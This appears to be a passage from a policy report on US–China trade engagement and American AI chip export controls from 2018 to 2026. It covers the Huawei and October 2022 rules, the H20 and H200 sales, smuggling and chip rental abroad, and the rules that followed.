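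Censorship fits the trade study better, since people can't learn from democracies they seldom see. Most students in the Beijing experiment didn't seek out foreign news even when access was free, and facial recognition gave the police a newer way to contain unrest. Taiwan also censored its press under martial law, but it could not filter every citizen's reading by computer. Still, the government chose to censor, so censorship shows how the party resisted change but not why.

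One possible reason, suggested by Robert Gates, is that Xi Jinping set out to reverse a loosening that growth had already produced. Tiezzi (2025) supports the timing in *China's Slide Into Dictatorship*, writing that China still had limited freedoms when Hu Jintao's rule ended in 2012 and that Xi has steadily reduced them. In 2013 the party circulated an internal directive, Document No. 9, that warned officials against constitutional democracy, civil society and a free press.

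Some loosening did happen. Rowen counted about 3,000 lawyers in China at the start of its reforms and 110,000 by 1997, and by the early 1990s villagers had elected 90 percent of village committees. But political rights made no lasting gain by Freedom House's measure. Rowen notes that China's score rose above the bottom rank during the 1980s, but Freedom House lowered it after the Tiananmen killings and has given China its worst rating for political rights ever since. In early 2012, months before Xi took over, Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2012* (2012) described a party with "no signs of loosening its grip on power". Hu's government had already sentenced the writer Liu Xiaobo to 11 years in prison in 2009 for his part in a petition for democracy. Xi intensified this existing repression, and civil liberties in particular worsened. Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2018* (2018) describes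 his government as undermining rule-of-law reforms that were already modest.

So Gates is probably right that the party saw social change as a threat, but nobody has shown how much of that change came from trade. Growth may also have strengthened the party directly, as Rowen's critics had warned. Most families have less reason to want a different government when the current one makes them richer every year. The political scientist Edward Friedman called China "an authoritarian success story" in an essay excerpted by China Digital Times.

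### What one country cannot show

The effect of engagement on Chinese politics is a difference between two quantities:

effect = China's freedom with engagement − China's freedom without it

No one can observe how China would have developed without engagement. Its freedom score of 9 out of 100 could mean that engagement did nothing, that it kept China from becoming even more repressive, or that it gave the party the money and technology to stay in power. Averages across countries don't help much, because they describe a typical country and China is an unusual one. Comparing China before and after 2001 doesn't help either, because too much else changed.

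Luck and personality also matter more in a single case. Seminar's *Can China become a democracy?* recounts that Zhao Ziyang, the reformist leader the party ousted in 1989, had suggested competitive elections for provincial congresses. If he had stayed in power, Rowen's forecast might have come true, and people might have credited trade with a change it had not caused.

The nearest thing to a comparison is a group of countries with different trade histories. *Democracy Report 2026* (2026), from the V-Dem Institute, a research group in Sweden, scores liberal democracy in 2025 from 0 to 1.

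| Country | Trade history | Score |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Export-led growth from the 1960s | 0.74 |
| Taiwan | Export-led growth from the 1960s | 0.70 |
| Singapore | Export-led growth from the 1960s | 0.36 |
| Vietnam | WTO member since 2007 | 0.10 |
| Cuba | American embargo since the 1960s | 0.06 |
| China | WTO member since 2001 | 0.04 |
| North Korea | Largely closed | 0.01 |

Singapore is far richer than China and not fully democratic, so China is not the only exception to Lipset's pattern. Vietnam, like China, opened its economy under a communist party that kept power. Cuba and North Korea suggest that isolation doesn't reliably free a country either. South Africa, the case defenders of sanctions usually cite, ended apartheid after years of foreign pressure, but it already had competitive elections for its white minority and was much easier to isolate than China would have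 been in 2000.

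## The chip controls of 2018 to 2022

In the 1990s, American officials repeatedly raised the maximum speed of computers that China could buy without a license. From 2018 they tightened export controls, and by October 2022 they were trying to keep China from buying or making the most advanced chips.

The official US view of China changed before the chip controls began. In its National Security Strategy of December 2017, the Trump administration wrote that earlier policies had assumed engagement would turn rivals into "benign actors and trustworthy partners", and that "this premise turned out to be false". Brookings' *Was pre-Trump U.S. policy towards China based on false premises* examines this passage. The political scientist Jost (2017) found that the strategy assumed that China would stay authoritarian, that it wanted to spread its system, and that this threatened the American way of life.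 He also noted that the administration had proposed few new policies to accompany them.

### The 2018 Act and the ZTE ban

Eight months later, Congress provided the legal basis for a new policy. The old export control law had lapsed, and for most of the time since 1994 presidents had kept the controls in force by declaring a national emergency. The Export Control Reform Act, which Trump signed on August 13, 2018, made them permanent. It required the Commerce Department to identify "emerging and foundational" technologies that needed control. It also covered work by Americans, even when they shipped nothing, if that work could help foreign weapons programs or military intelligence services.

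That spring the department had shown how much harm it could do to a company that relied on American chips. In April it found that ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecom equipment, had lied about punishing employees who broke American sanctions on Iran and North Korea, and it banned American companies from supplying ZTE for seven years. ZTE soon stopped most of its business. Trump then took up the case at Xi Jinping's request, and in July the department lifted the ban after ZTE agreed to pay a $1 billion fine. According to *China's New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, the episode led China's leaders to see chips mainly as a matter of national security.

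### How Huawei lost its chips

In May 2019 the department put Huawei and 68 of its affiliates on the Entity List. It cited a criminal case in which prosecutors accused Huawei of evading sanctions on Iran, which the company denied. Trump also treated the listing as something he could bargain with. After meeting Xi in Osaka that June, he said American companies could go on selling some products to Huawei. Davis notes that Trump also spoke then of the two countries as possible "strategic partners", a phrase from the Clinton years.

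The listing also had a gap, because American export law covered most foreign-made goods only if American parts made up more than a quarter of their value. Huawei designed its own phone chips through a subsidiary, HiSilicon, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured them with few American parts, so Huawei kept getting them.

In May 2020 the department closed most of this gap by expanding the foreign direct product rule, which extends export controls to goods made abroad with American technology. Practically every advanced chip factory in the world used American software and machines, and any that did now needed an American license to make chips that Huawei had designed. Huawei could still buy chips that other companies had designed, so in August the department extended the rule to those too. TSMC stopped deliveries in mid-September.

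Huawei had briefly been the world's largest smartphone seller that year, but its revenue fell by 29 percent in 2021. Officials still considered licenses for equipment below the 5G level case by case, so the company was never cut off completely.

Davis dates the real end of engagement to March 2020, when Trump began calling Covid "the China virus" and gave the hawks in his administration a free hand. The rule on Huawei's chips came two months later. But officials had been discussing it since the winter, so the pandemic may have removed Trump's hesitation without giving them the idea.

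### "As large of a lead as possible"

After the Huawei rule punished one company, the Biden administration applied the same method to China's access to advanced computing. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, explained the principle on September 16, 2022, in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2022). He said that the United States had previously used a "sliding scale" and tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead, but that it now had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in technologies as basic as advanced chips.

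Under a sliding scale, the level of technology China may buy rises whenever the American level does. When American companies move to a new generation of chips, officials let China buy a generation they would have refused a few years earlier. The rising computer limits of the 1990s worked in roughly this way. Under Sullivan's principle, officials can keep the limit fixed while the technology advances, so the gap widens every year.

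The sanctions on Russia after its invasion of Ukraine also encouraged Sullivan. He said they had forced Russia to use dishwasher chips in military equipment, and that export controls could therefore wear down an adversary as well as prevent sales. In the 1990s the Commerce Department had argued that selling computers abroad paid for the research that kept America ahead. Sullivan wanted the government to pay for more of that research, and pointed to the $52 billion that Congress had just approved for American chip production and research.

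### The rule of October 7, 2022

Three weeks later the Commerce Department put the principle into law. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a rule from the department's export licensing agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, restricted chips, the means of making them, and the work of Americans who might help make them. The bureau cited urgency to justify skipping the public consultation that the 2018 Act requires for emerging technologies.

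A chip needed a license for China if it passed two tests at once:

bits per operation × trillions of operations per second ≥ 4,800

speed of its links to other chips ≥ 600 gigabytes per second

A chip reaches the first limit exactly if it performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers or 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. The rule included the second test because companies train large AI models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. Powerful chips for single machines, such as game consoles, usually have slower links and stayed legal.

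Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, soon made versions for China that passed one test and failed the other.

| Nvidia chip | First test (limit 4,800) | Link speed (limit 600) | License needed in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes |
| A800, for China | 4,992 | 400 | No |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | Yes |
| H800, for China | about 15,800 | 400 | No |

The H800 had more than three times the computing power at which the restrictions applied, and customers could partly compensate for its slower links with clever programming. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on H800s, according to Allen (2025), a CSIS researcher. In October 2023 the bureau dropped the link speed test, so the H800 needed a license too.

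The limits on manufacturing applied to Chinese factories that could make any of these:

- logic chips, which do the calculating, at 16 or 14 nanometers or below (smaller numbers mean denser, more advanced chips), or with the three-dimensional transistors typical of that generation
- flash memory, which stores data, with 128 or more layers
- working memory (DRAM) at 18 nanometers or below

Suppliers needed a license to send such a factory anything covered by American export law, and to send certain specialized machines to any factory in China. American citizens, residents and companies also needed a license to deliver or service foreign equipment for the advanced factories, and American toolmakers quickly called their engineers home. Officials would deny most applications by default, but promised to consider those for factories in China owned by American or allied companies case by case.

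The bureau also applied the foreign direct product rule to the chips themselves, so a Chinese designer could not have a restricted AI chip made in Taiwan. It tightened the rules further for 28 organizations already on the Entity List, including military supercomputing centers and some of the companies that Washington had listed over Xinjiang.

CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, also by Allen, describes the policy as "strangling with an intent to kill" and explains why the limits came as a package. After it became public in early September that Washington had told Nvidia to stop selling its best chips to China, critics objected that Chinese designers would gain the customers they had always lacked. Allen agrees that a ban on sales alone would have had that effect. Blocking design software, chipmaking machines and the parts for those machines was meant to keep Chinese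 companies from supplying those customers.

The bureau justified the rule by writing that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions and improve radar and electronic warfare, to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and to monitor its own citizens without regard for human rights. It also argued that China's policy of military-civil fusion, which aims to make civilian technology available to the armed forces, had made it hard for a seller to know where a chip would end up.

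Experience supported that last argument. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its best processors to China's National University of Defense Technology. Allen reports that the university obtained them through shell companies and used them in new supercomputers. If officials cannot separate military buyers from civilian ones, they have to allow sales to both or to neither. That reasoning would hold even if no one had ever expected China to become freer.

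### The Dutch and Japanese controls

China needed some chipmaking machines that American companies did not make. The Dutch company ASML is the only producer of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips, and Japanese companies such as Tokyo Electron compete directly with American toolmakers. If only the Americans withdrew, their rivals could take the business and China would still get much of the equipment it wanted.

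Under American pressure, the Dutch government had withheld a license for ASML's most advanced machines since 2019. After talks with Washington, the Netherlands and Japan announced broader controls in March 2023. Japan's controls took effect in July and covered 23 kinds of equipment. The Dutch controls took effect in September and covered the best of ASML's older type of machine, which can still make advanced chips if a factory repeats the printing several times. CSIS's *Blocking China's Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security* puts the combined American, Japanese and Dutch share of world sales of advanced chipmaking equipment at nearly 90 percent.

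Neither the Netherlands nor Japan named China. The Dutch trade minister wrote to parliament about military uses and unwanted strategic dependence, and Japanese officials spoke of preventing military use. Chinese factories had time to stock up in the months between the American rule and the allied ones.

### What officials said, and what they did

Vice President Mike Pence made the fullest official statement of disappointment in October 2018. In *On the Administration's Policy toward China* (Pence, 2018), he recalled that after the Soviet collapse "we assumed that a free China was inevitable", and that Washington had supported China's WTO entry in the hope that freedom would grow there. He said that hope had "gone unfulfilled" and accused China of stealing military designs, taking American industry, militarizing the South China Sea and meddling in American elections.

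In his speech on China, Pence complained that the country had built its surveillance state "often with the help of U.S. technology", but the responses he stressed were a $716 billion defense budget and tariffs on $250 billion of Chinese goods. Brookings' *Who was Mike Pence really addressing in his speech on China* reads the speech as mainly an attempt to prepare Americans for a more hostile policy. The speech is better evidence of what the White House thought would persuade voters than of what motivated the officials who write export rules.

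Sullivan (2023) made both arguments in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Renewing American Economic Leadership* but kept them separate. He said that international economic policy had relied on the premise that integration would make countries "more responsible and open", and that in many cases it had not. He used this to justify subsidies for American industry and a new kind of trade agreement. Later in the speech, he said the chip controls were "premised on straightforward national security concerns".

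| Source | Reasons given | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| National Security Strategy, 2017 | Failed premise of engagement, unfair trade, military rivalry | Few new ones |
| Pence, 2018 | Failed hope of freedom, theft, lost industry, military build-up | Tariffs, defense spending |
| Huawei listing, 2019 | Alleged evasion of Iran sanctions | License requirement |
| Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022 | Military modernization, weapons design, surveillance | Chip and tool controls |
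| Sullivan, 2023 | Failed premise of integration; for chips, national security | Subsidies; chip controls |

Officials cited the failed bet to explain their general attitude to China, but gave narrower security reasons for restricting particular technologies. Those reasons may not be the real ones, since citing security helps a government defend a trade restriction legally. But actions from before 2017 also fit the security explanation. The Obama administration blocked the Intel sales, and Davis notes that by the end of its term it was stopping Chinese bids for American chip companies out of military concern.

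The failed bet helps explain why Washington stopped favoring trade by default. Licensing officials in the 1990s rarely claimed that computers would make China free, but they worked for presidents who said that trade in general would, which made each sale easier to defend. By 2018 an official who wanted to approve a doubtful export could no longer argue that China was liberalizing. CNAS's *Trump's NSS takes a harder line on China* (2017), a comment from another Washington think tank, lists China's failure to liberalize along with its trade practices and military build-up as reasons to abandon the old assumption.

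Washington restricted chips because they mattered for weapons and AI and because it could withhold them. The failed bet does not explain that choice, since disappointment with Chinese politics applies equally to cars, soybeans and furniture, and trade between the United States and China set a record in 2022, the year of the rule. CSIS's *Mismatch of Strategy and Budgets in AI Chip Export Controls* reports that American companies designed more than 90 percent of the AI chips in Chinese data centers, and that Chinese military buyers had openly asked for them in procurement documents.

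A democratic China with the same armed forces might have faced a milder rule. India, a democracy, shared a licensing tier with China in 1996, and President Reagan put tariffs on Japanese electronics in 1987 in a dispute over chips, but neither country faced anything as severe as the controls of 2022. The objection about surveillance would not have applied to a freer China, and American generals would probably have worried less about it. Political disappointment may therefore have strengthened the military case for the controls, even though it was not part of the stated case.

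### Chinese chipmaking since 2022

China's total output of chips fell in 2022 and has grown every year since. The figures below combine the Chinese statistics bureau's count of chips with the equipment industry association SEMI's estimates of spending on chipmaking equipment.

| Year | Chips made in China | Spending on chipmaking equipment |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 359 billion | $29.6 billion |
| 2022 | 324 billion | $28.3 billion |
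| 2023 | 351 billion | $36.6 billion |
| 2024 | 451 billion | $49.6 billion |

Output rose again to about 484 billion chips in 2025. These totals are a poor measure of the controls' effect, because a cheap washing machine chip counts the same as an AI processor, and the rule did not restrict ordinary chips. Equipment spending rose partly to supply factories for ordinary chips and partly because buyers rushed to buy before the next restriction. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14 percent in 2022 to 41 percent in 2024, then fell to 33 percent in 2025.

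Chinese manufacturers have passed all three of the 2022 thresholds. In 2023 the consultancy TechInsights took apart a new Huawei phone and found a 7-nanometer processor made by SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. SMIC made the processor on older Dutch machines by printing the pattern several times, which is slower and wastes more chips. TechInsights has also found Chinese flash memory with more than 200 layers and working memory at 16 nanometers.

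The shortage is clearest in the number of advanced chips. Jeffrey Kessler, who ran the export control bureau, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg later reported that Huawei hoped to make about 600,000 of its leading model in 2026. Nvidia sells millions a year. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", according to CSIS's *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*. He also said that Chinese companies needed two to four times as much computing power to get the same results. Liang had a reason to exaggerate, since hardship made DeepSeek's models look more impressive, but Tencent's cloud business complained of the same shortage in 2025.

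Critics such as Triolo, a consultant who advises companies on China, argue that the controls sped up China's replacement of American technology. In *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, he writes that they also cost American toolmakers sales that had paid for their research, and that nobody weighed the costs and benefits before the October rule. He adds that by 2022 the industry no longer considered 14-nanometer chips advanced. That would be a fair objection if the rule were meant to protect only the newest technology, but Sullivan wanted the widest possible lead, and a limit well behind the frontier serves that aim.

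Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found in 2024 that American suppliers lost about $130 billion in combined market value when their Chinese customers came under export controls. China also retaliated in April 2025 by requiring export licenses for seven rare earth elements and the magnets made from them, which American missiles need.

Defenders of the controls reply that China wanted its own chips long before 2022. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2025), which favors tight controls, calls self-reliance longstanding party doctrine. Made in China 2025 dates from 2015. A senior American official told CSIS that on a scale of one to ten, China's effort to remove American technology from its chip supply was "already an eleven" before the October rule.

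That is convincing about the government's wishes but less so about Chinese companies. A chipmaker that can buy the best American machine has little reason to risk its production on a worse Chinese one, whatever the party says. The controls took away the option of buying the American machine. Naura, China's largest toolmaker, roughly doubled its revenue between 2022 and 2024, and Reuters reported in December 2025 that officials were requiring chipmakers to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from Chinese suppliers. Before 2022 the party's goal often conflicted with the companies' commercial interest, and American policy reduced that conflict.

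Even if Chinese tools improve faster, China can still end up further behind than it would have been under open trade. Reuters also reported that month that a Shenzhen laboratory had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine. The machine had not yet produced a working chip, and the government was aiming for 2028. ASML's customers have sold chips made with its extreme ultraviolet machines since 2019.

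## Chip sales and AI talks with China, 2025 to 2026

Some officials in Washington tightened the chip controls, while others looked for a reason to keep selling and no longer said that trade would make China freer. On July 15, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC that the United States should sell China enough chips that Chinese developers "get addicted to the American technology stack", Quartz reported. The stack is the chips and the software and services that run on them.

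### The dependence argument

Lutnick's remark compresses an argument that runs through five steps.

1. China can make AI chips of its own, so a ban on sales does not leave it without any.
2. If American companies offer something slightly better, Chinese companies will buy American.
3. Their engineers then write software for American chips, which makes it expensive to change suppliers.
4. Chinese chipmakers lose the sales and experience they need to catch up.
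5. American companies earn money for research, and Washington keeps control of a supply that China needs.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had been making a similar case for months. In May 2025 he called the export controls a failure and said Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market had fallen from about 95 percent to 50 percent since the start of Biden's presidency. David Sacks, who advised Trump on AI, argued that a ban would give Huawei the whole Chinese market, along with profits it could use to compete elsewhere. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that technology companies help fund, estimated that losing every Chinese customer would cost American chip companies about $77 billion in sales in the first year.

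The third step has the best evidence. Most AI engineers use CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and code that others have tuned for it over years. An engineer who moves to Huawei's chips has to replace or retest much of that code. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek, with official encouragement, had tried to train a new model on Huawei chips but had gone back to Nvidia's for the training.

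Critics attacked the fourth step, because Chinese chipmakers were short of manufacturing capacity and had plenty of customers. At any time,

China's AI computing power = chips made in China + chips imported + chips smuggled in + chips rented abroad

Suppose Chinese companies want two million AI chips and Chinese factories can make 600,000. If Nvidia sells China another 500,000, the Chinese factories still sell everything they make, and the country has 1.1 million chips. Imports take sales from Chinese manufacturers only when the total supply approaches what customers want. Supporters of the sales can reply that a Chinese chipmaker expecting to compete with Nvidia in a few years will find it harder to raise money now. But that effect is slow and uncertain, while China gets the added computing power as soon as the chips arrive.

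The critics also denied that the chip was obsolete. Lutnick had called the H20, which Nvidia designed for China, the company's "fourth best" chip. Three days later the chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) replied in a letter that the H20 significantly outperformed anything Chinese chipmakers could then produce. Former officials and other security specialists made the same objection in an open letter from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025).

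Their objection depends on how the chip is used. The H20 is slow at arithmetic, which limits its use in training large models. But a chip running a trained model for users often spends much of its time waiting for data from memory, and the H20's memory is faster than that of the far more powerful H100.

### The H20 sales that mostly did not happen

The administration had stopped H20 sales to China in April 2025 by requiring a license, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge on unsold chips and supply contracts. In July the administration reversed that decision after Trump met Huang, and Nvidia said it could have sold $8 billion of H20s in that quarter, according to Newsio's *Commerce Secretary Lutnick says China is only getting Nvidia's 4th best AI* (2025). In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from these sales.

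Lutnick's argument may not have been the main reason for the reversal. Trivium China's *Trump administration explains U-turn on H20 chip sales to China* (2025) notes that in the same interview he linked the sales to a deal on rare earth magnets. China had restricted exports of the magnets that spring, and American manufacturers were running short. Washington may have traded chips for magnets and then explained the trade as a plan to keep China dependent.

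Beijing did not want its companies to depend on the H20. At the end of July, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chip contained a backdoor or a hidden way to shut it down remotely, which Nvidia denied. Officials then told the big technology companies to stop ordering it. Tom's Hardware's *China tells tech giants to halt Nvidia H20 orders* cites a *Financial Times* report that Lutnick's "addicted" remark had intensified the campaign and that Chinese leaders found it "insulting". The word recalled the opium that British merchants sold in China in the nineteenth century.

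The remark probably sped up a decision more than it caused one, since Chinese regulators had already discouraged H20 purchases in 2024. In the quarter ending in October 2025, Nvidia sold about $50 million of H20s, less than one percent of the $8 billion it had mentioned in July. In October, Huang said that the company's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen to zero.

### The H200 and its 25 percent charge

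On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell a much better chip, the H200, to approved customers in China, and that the government would take 25 percent. The same day, the Justice Department said it had broken up a network accused of smuggling, or trying to smuggle, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips to China.

The table below uses the same measure of computing power as the October 2022 rule.

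| | Computing power | Memory speed (gigabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | about 2,400 | 4,000 |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 4,800 |
| Ceiling for China, January 2026 | 21,000 | 6,500 |
| B200, from Nvidia's next generation | about 36,000 | 8,000 |

The H200 has more than six times the computing power of the H20 and more than three times the threshold at which the 2022 rule first required a license. Jake Sullivan, who had set the goal of the largest possible lead, told *The New York Times* that China's main problem was a shortage of computing power and that Trump was solving it for them.

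The formal rule, in the Federal Register (2026), took effect on January 15, 2026. Until then officials had presumed that they would refuse such sales, and now they would decide case by case. An exporter has to certify, among other things, that:

- American customers will not wait longer because of the sale.
- The factories that make the chips will not neglect American orders for similar or better ones.
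- An independent laboratory in the United States will test the chips before they leave.
- The buyer will check its own customers and keep unauthorized ones from using the chips remotely.

A company also may not ship more than half as many units of a product to China and Macau as it has shipped to American customers. If it has shipped a million H200s to Americans, it may ship up to 500,000 to China and Macau.

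The testing requirement also gave the government a way to collect its 25 percent even though the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Most of Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan and have to be imported before an American laboratory can test them. In the same week, Trump put a 25 percent tariff on certain advanced chips that enter the country and then leave again.

Most of the conditions protect American buyers from a shortage. None tests whether Chinese companies are becoming more reliant on American technology, the result Lutnick had wanted. In the preamble, the Commerce Department justifies the change by citing the need to maintain American technological superiority.

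Chinese customers were slow to buy. In January Reuters reported that Chinese customs officers had been told not to let the H200 in, and later that Beijing had approved a first batch for a few large companies. Nvidia's finance chief said in late February that the company had earned nothing from the H200 in China and did not know whether Beijing would allow any imports. When Trump visited Beijing in May, the sales were still uncertain, according to MLex's *US, China agree on AI safeguards for advanced models* (2026).

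Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that there had been "a paucity of orders" because China was building its own chip industry, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He thought the Chinese were probably many years behind.

### A bet on dependence instead of freedom

Engagement's supporters had hoped that trade would give Chinese people more choices, while Lutnick hoped it would reduce the choices of Chinese companies. His bet could succeed even if the Communist Party never reformed. It is closer to the "run faster" argument of the 1990s, which held that exports pay for American research, but it adds the claim that sales would also hold the buyer back.

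Lutnick's argument shares a weakness with Clinton's argument of 2000, which explained why Chinese citizens would want more freedom but not why the party would grant it. Lutnick explained why Chinese companies would want American chips, but not why the party would let them buy enough to become dependent. Companies may want the best product available, but a government that expects the United States to cut off the supply in a crisis has no interest in the bargain, and Washington had cut off the H20 only three months before Lutnick spoke.

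That points to a conflict in the argument. Dependence gives Washington power over China only if Washington might use its control over the supply, but threatening to use it gives Chinese officials a reason to pay for worse chips made at home. They had seen what happened to ZTE and Huawei, and Germany's reliance on Russian gas had shown how a supplier can exploit its customers.

So far the evidence is against the bet. Sacks himself said in December 2025, days after the H200 decision, that China was rejecting the chips because it wanted independence in semiconductors. In November 2025 Reuters reported that Beijing had barred foreign AI chips from data centers that received state money. A supporter could argue that the offer came too late, after the controls had made China distrust American suppliers, though nobody can test that. Unlike the hope that trade would liberalize China, this bet produced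 a result within months, because companies report sales every quarter.

Despite the weak sales, Chinese companies still wanted American chips and kept getting them through smuggling and by renting them in other countries.

### Smuggled and rented chips

Estimates of chip smuggling vary widely. In June 2025 two researchers writing for CNAS, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. A month earlier Huang had said there was no evidence of diversion. In July the *Financial Times* reported that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in the three months after the H20 ban.

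Criminal cases give a minimum for the amount of smuggling, and that minimum has risen. In March 2026, in addition to the case of the $160 million network, prosecutors charged three people connected with the server maker Super Micro over servers worth about $2.5 billion that went to a company in Southeast Asia, alleging that many of the servers ended up in China. These cases make Huang's flat denial hard to believe. The middle estimate could still be several times too high or too low, because successful smuggling leaves few records.

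Renting chips abroad was simpler and, in most cases, legal. American export law governs the shipment of chips, so a Chinese company could send its data to a machine in Malaysia, train a model there and bring the result home. *The Wall Street Journal* described four Chinese engineers who flew to Kuala Lumpur in March 2025, each with 15 hard drives in their luggage, to train models on 300 rented Nvidia servers. Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, told Congress that the cloud gave China "a real tool to sidestep" the controls. His bill to extend the controls to remote access passed the House, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

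Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, rents computing power to Chinese customers from data centers in Southeast Asia, and American investigators suspect that it also diverted Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce Department began investigating the company in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025. In early November 2026 Huang resigned from Nvidia after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who had once led Megaspeed. The Justice Department is conducting a criminal investigation, and Singapore's government has confirmed its own inquiry into possible false declarations about servers sent on to Malaysia.

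The affair turned a known gap in the rules into an urgent political problem. Bessent said Lutnick's department had been late to restrict Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed. Trump suggested Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, so the trade truce may also have delayed enforcement.

### The rule of November 2026

On November 16 the Commerce Department announced a rule on rented computing, which took effect three days later. Unusually, BIS (2026), the department's export control bureau, said the rule had been "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. This suggests that Lutnick had lost control of the policy he had defended on television.

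According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Morrison Foerster, a seller now needs a license to ship advanced AI chips anywhere in the world if it knows that the receiving data center will provide "significant" computing to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The same applies to computing for those companies' foreign subsidiaries. The threshold is a total of 12 million across all the chips, on the measure of computing power in the table above.

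Suppose a Malaysian data center rents 1,000 H200s to a company in Beijing. At 15,800 each, the chips have a total processing performance of 15.8 million, so whoever sells them to the data center needs a license. With 700 chips, the total would be about 11 million and the rule would not apply. Splitting the 1,000 chips between two sites that work as one would not avoid the requirement, because the rule counts linked data centers together. The operator would also need a license to take chips it bought for a permitted customer and later give them to a Chinese one.

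The threshold is low compared with what it takes to train a large model. DeepSeek reported training V3, the model on which it built R1, with 2,048 H800 chips, which have a combined total processing performance of about 32 million. A Chinese company can still rent enough computing power to run a service or train a smaller model, but it would need several unconnected data centers to match what DeepSeek had.

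The rule also adds license requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which officials consider more likely than most countries to let chips pass to forbidden buyers. Companies with American headquarters are exempt from these requirements if the sellers report the shipments. American cloud companies can therefore keep building in Malaysia more easily than Malaysian companies, though the limit on Chinese customers applies to both.

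Data centers that were already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license to continue. Those that continue without one may "face future export restrictions", which matters to operators who need to buy new chips every few years. Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider challenging the threshold and the way sites are added up before public comments close in January, and calls some of the government's claims about earlier deployments contestable.

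Washington now restricts large rentals of American chips everywhere, while still considering sales of H200s to China itself. This fits badly with the dependence argument, because renting leaves a Chinese company more dependent than buying does. A supplier can cut off a company that rents chips abroad within hours, but it can't take back chips sold to a data center in Beijing.

One reason for the difference is that the chips for rent abroad may be newer and more powerful than the H200. Another is that the Treasury earns 25 percent on an H200 sale and nothing on a rental in Malaysia. But a policy meant mainly to make Chinese developers dependent would have done the opposite. Officials now seem more concerned with how much computing power Chinese companies have than with whose chips they use.

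### Selling the whole stack to other countries

The administration has also applied a version of the dependence argument to the rest of the world, where it is more likely to work. On July 23, 2025, eight days after Lutnick's interview, Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up a program to promote exports of complete AI packages, made up of chips, data systems, models, security measures and applications. Groups of companies would offer the packages, and the government would help with diplomacy and finance. One stated purpose of the order is to reduce other countries' dependence on AI from America's adversaries.

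According to Asia Times (2026), China formed its own AI partnerships with 28 nations, mostly developing ones, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. A country that chooses one supplier's chips, models and engineers may find it hard to switch later, for the same reasons that DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

The Gulf monarchies were the first big customers. During Trump's visit in May 2025, the United Arab Emirates agreed to build a huge AI campus in Abu Dhabi with American companies, and Saudi Arabia's new state-backed AI company, Humain, announced large purchases from Nvidia. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized Humain and G42, the leading Emirati AI company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements.

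American officials had already shown that access to chips could change a Gulf company's conduct. Under pressure from Washington, G42 began removing Chinese equipment from its systems and sold its stakes in Chinese companies, and in April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it. Washington set conditions rather than waiting for incentives to change G42's behavior. G42 met them because the Emirati government wanted American technology and had no plan to replace it with its own, whereas the Chinese government does have such a plan.

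The bargain covers security, but neither the Emirates nor Saudi Arabia, both rated "Not Free" by Freedom House, had to promise political reform. Trump's order calls for the world to adopt American "standards, and governance models" along with the technology, but as a way to keep American dominance and strengthen alliances.

Critics worried that Chinese companies would obtain the chips through the Gulf. The November 2026 rule partly addresses this concern, because the limit on renting to Chinese customers applies there too and the rule restores license requirements for groups of countries that include the Gulf monarchies. It also formally repeals most of a January 2025 Biden administration rule that would have sorted all countries into tiers for access to AI chips. The Trump administration had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that earlier rule.

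### Three meetings and an incident channel

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026: in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. AI came up at each meeting. Trump prefers to call AI "super intelligence".

In May the two governments agreed to establish shared guardrails for advanced AI models, according to MLex. *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (Liu, 2026), by a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, compares their official accounts of the visit and finds that both used the word "stability" but meant different things by it. The White House stressed practical deals, while Beijing stressed a doctrine for relations between the two powers. The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) predicted that later meetings would manage tensions and test commitments without settling the main conflicts.

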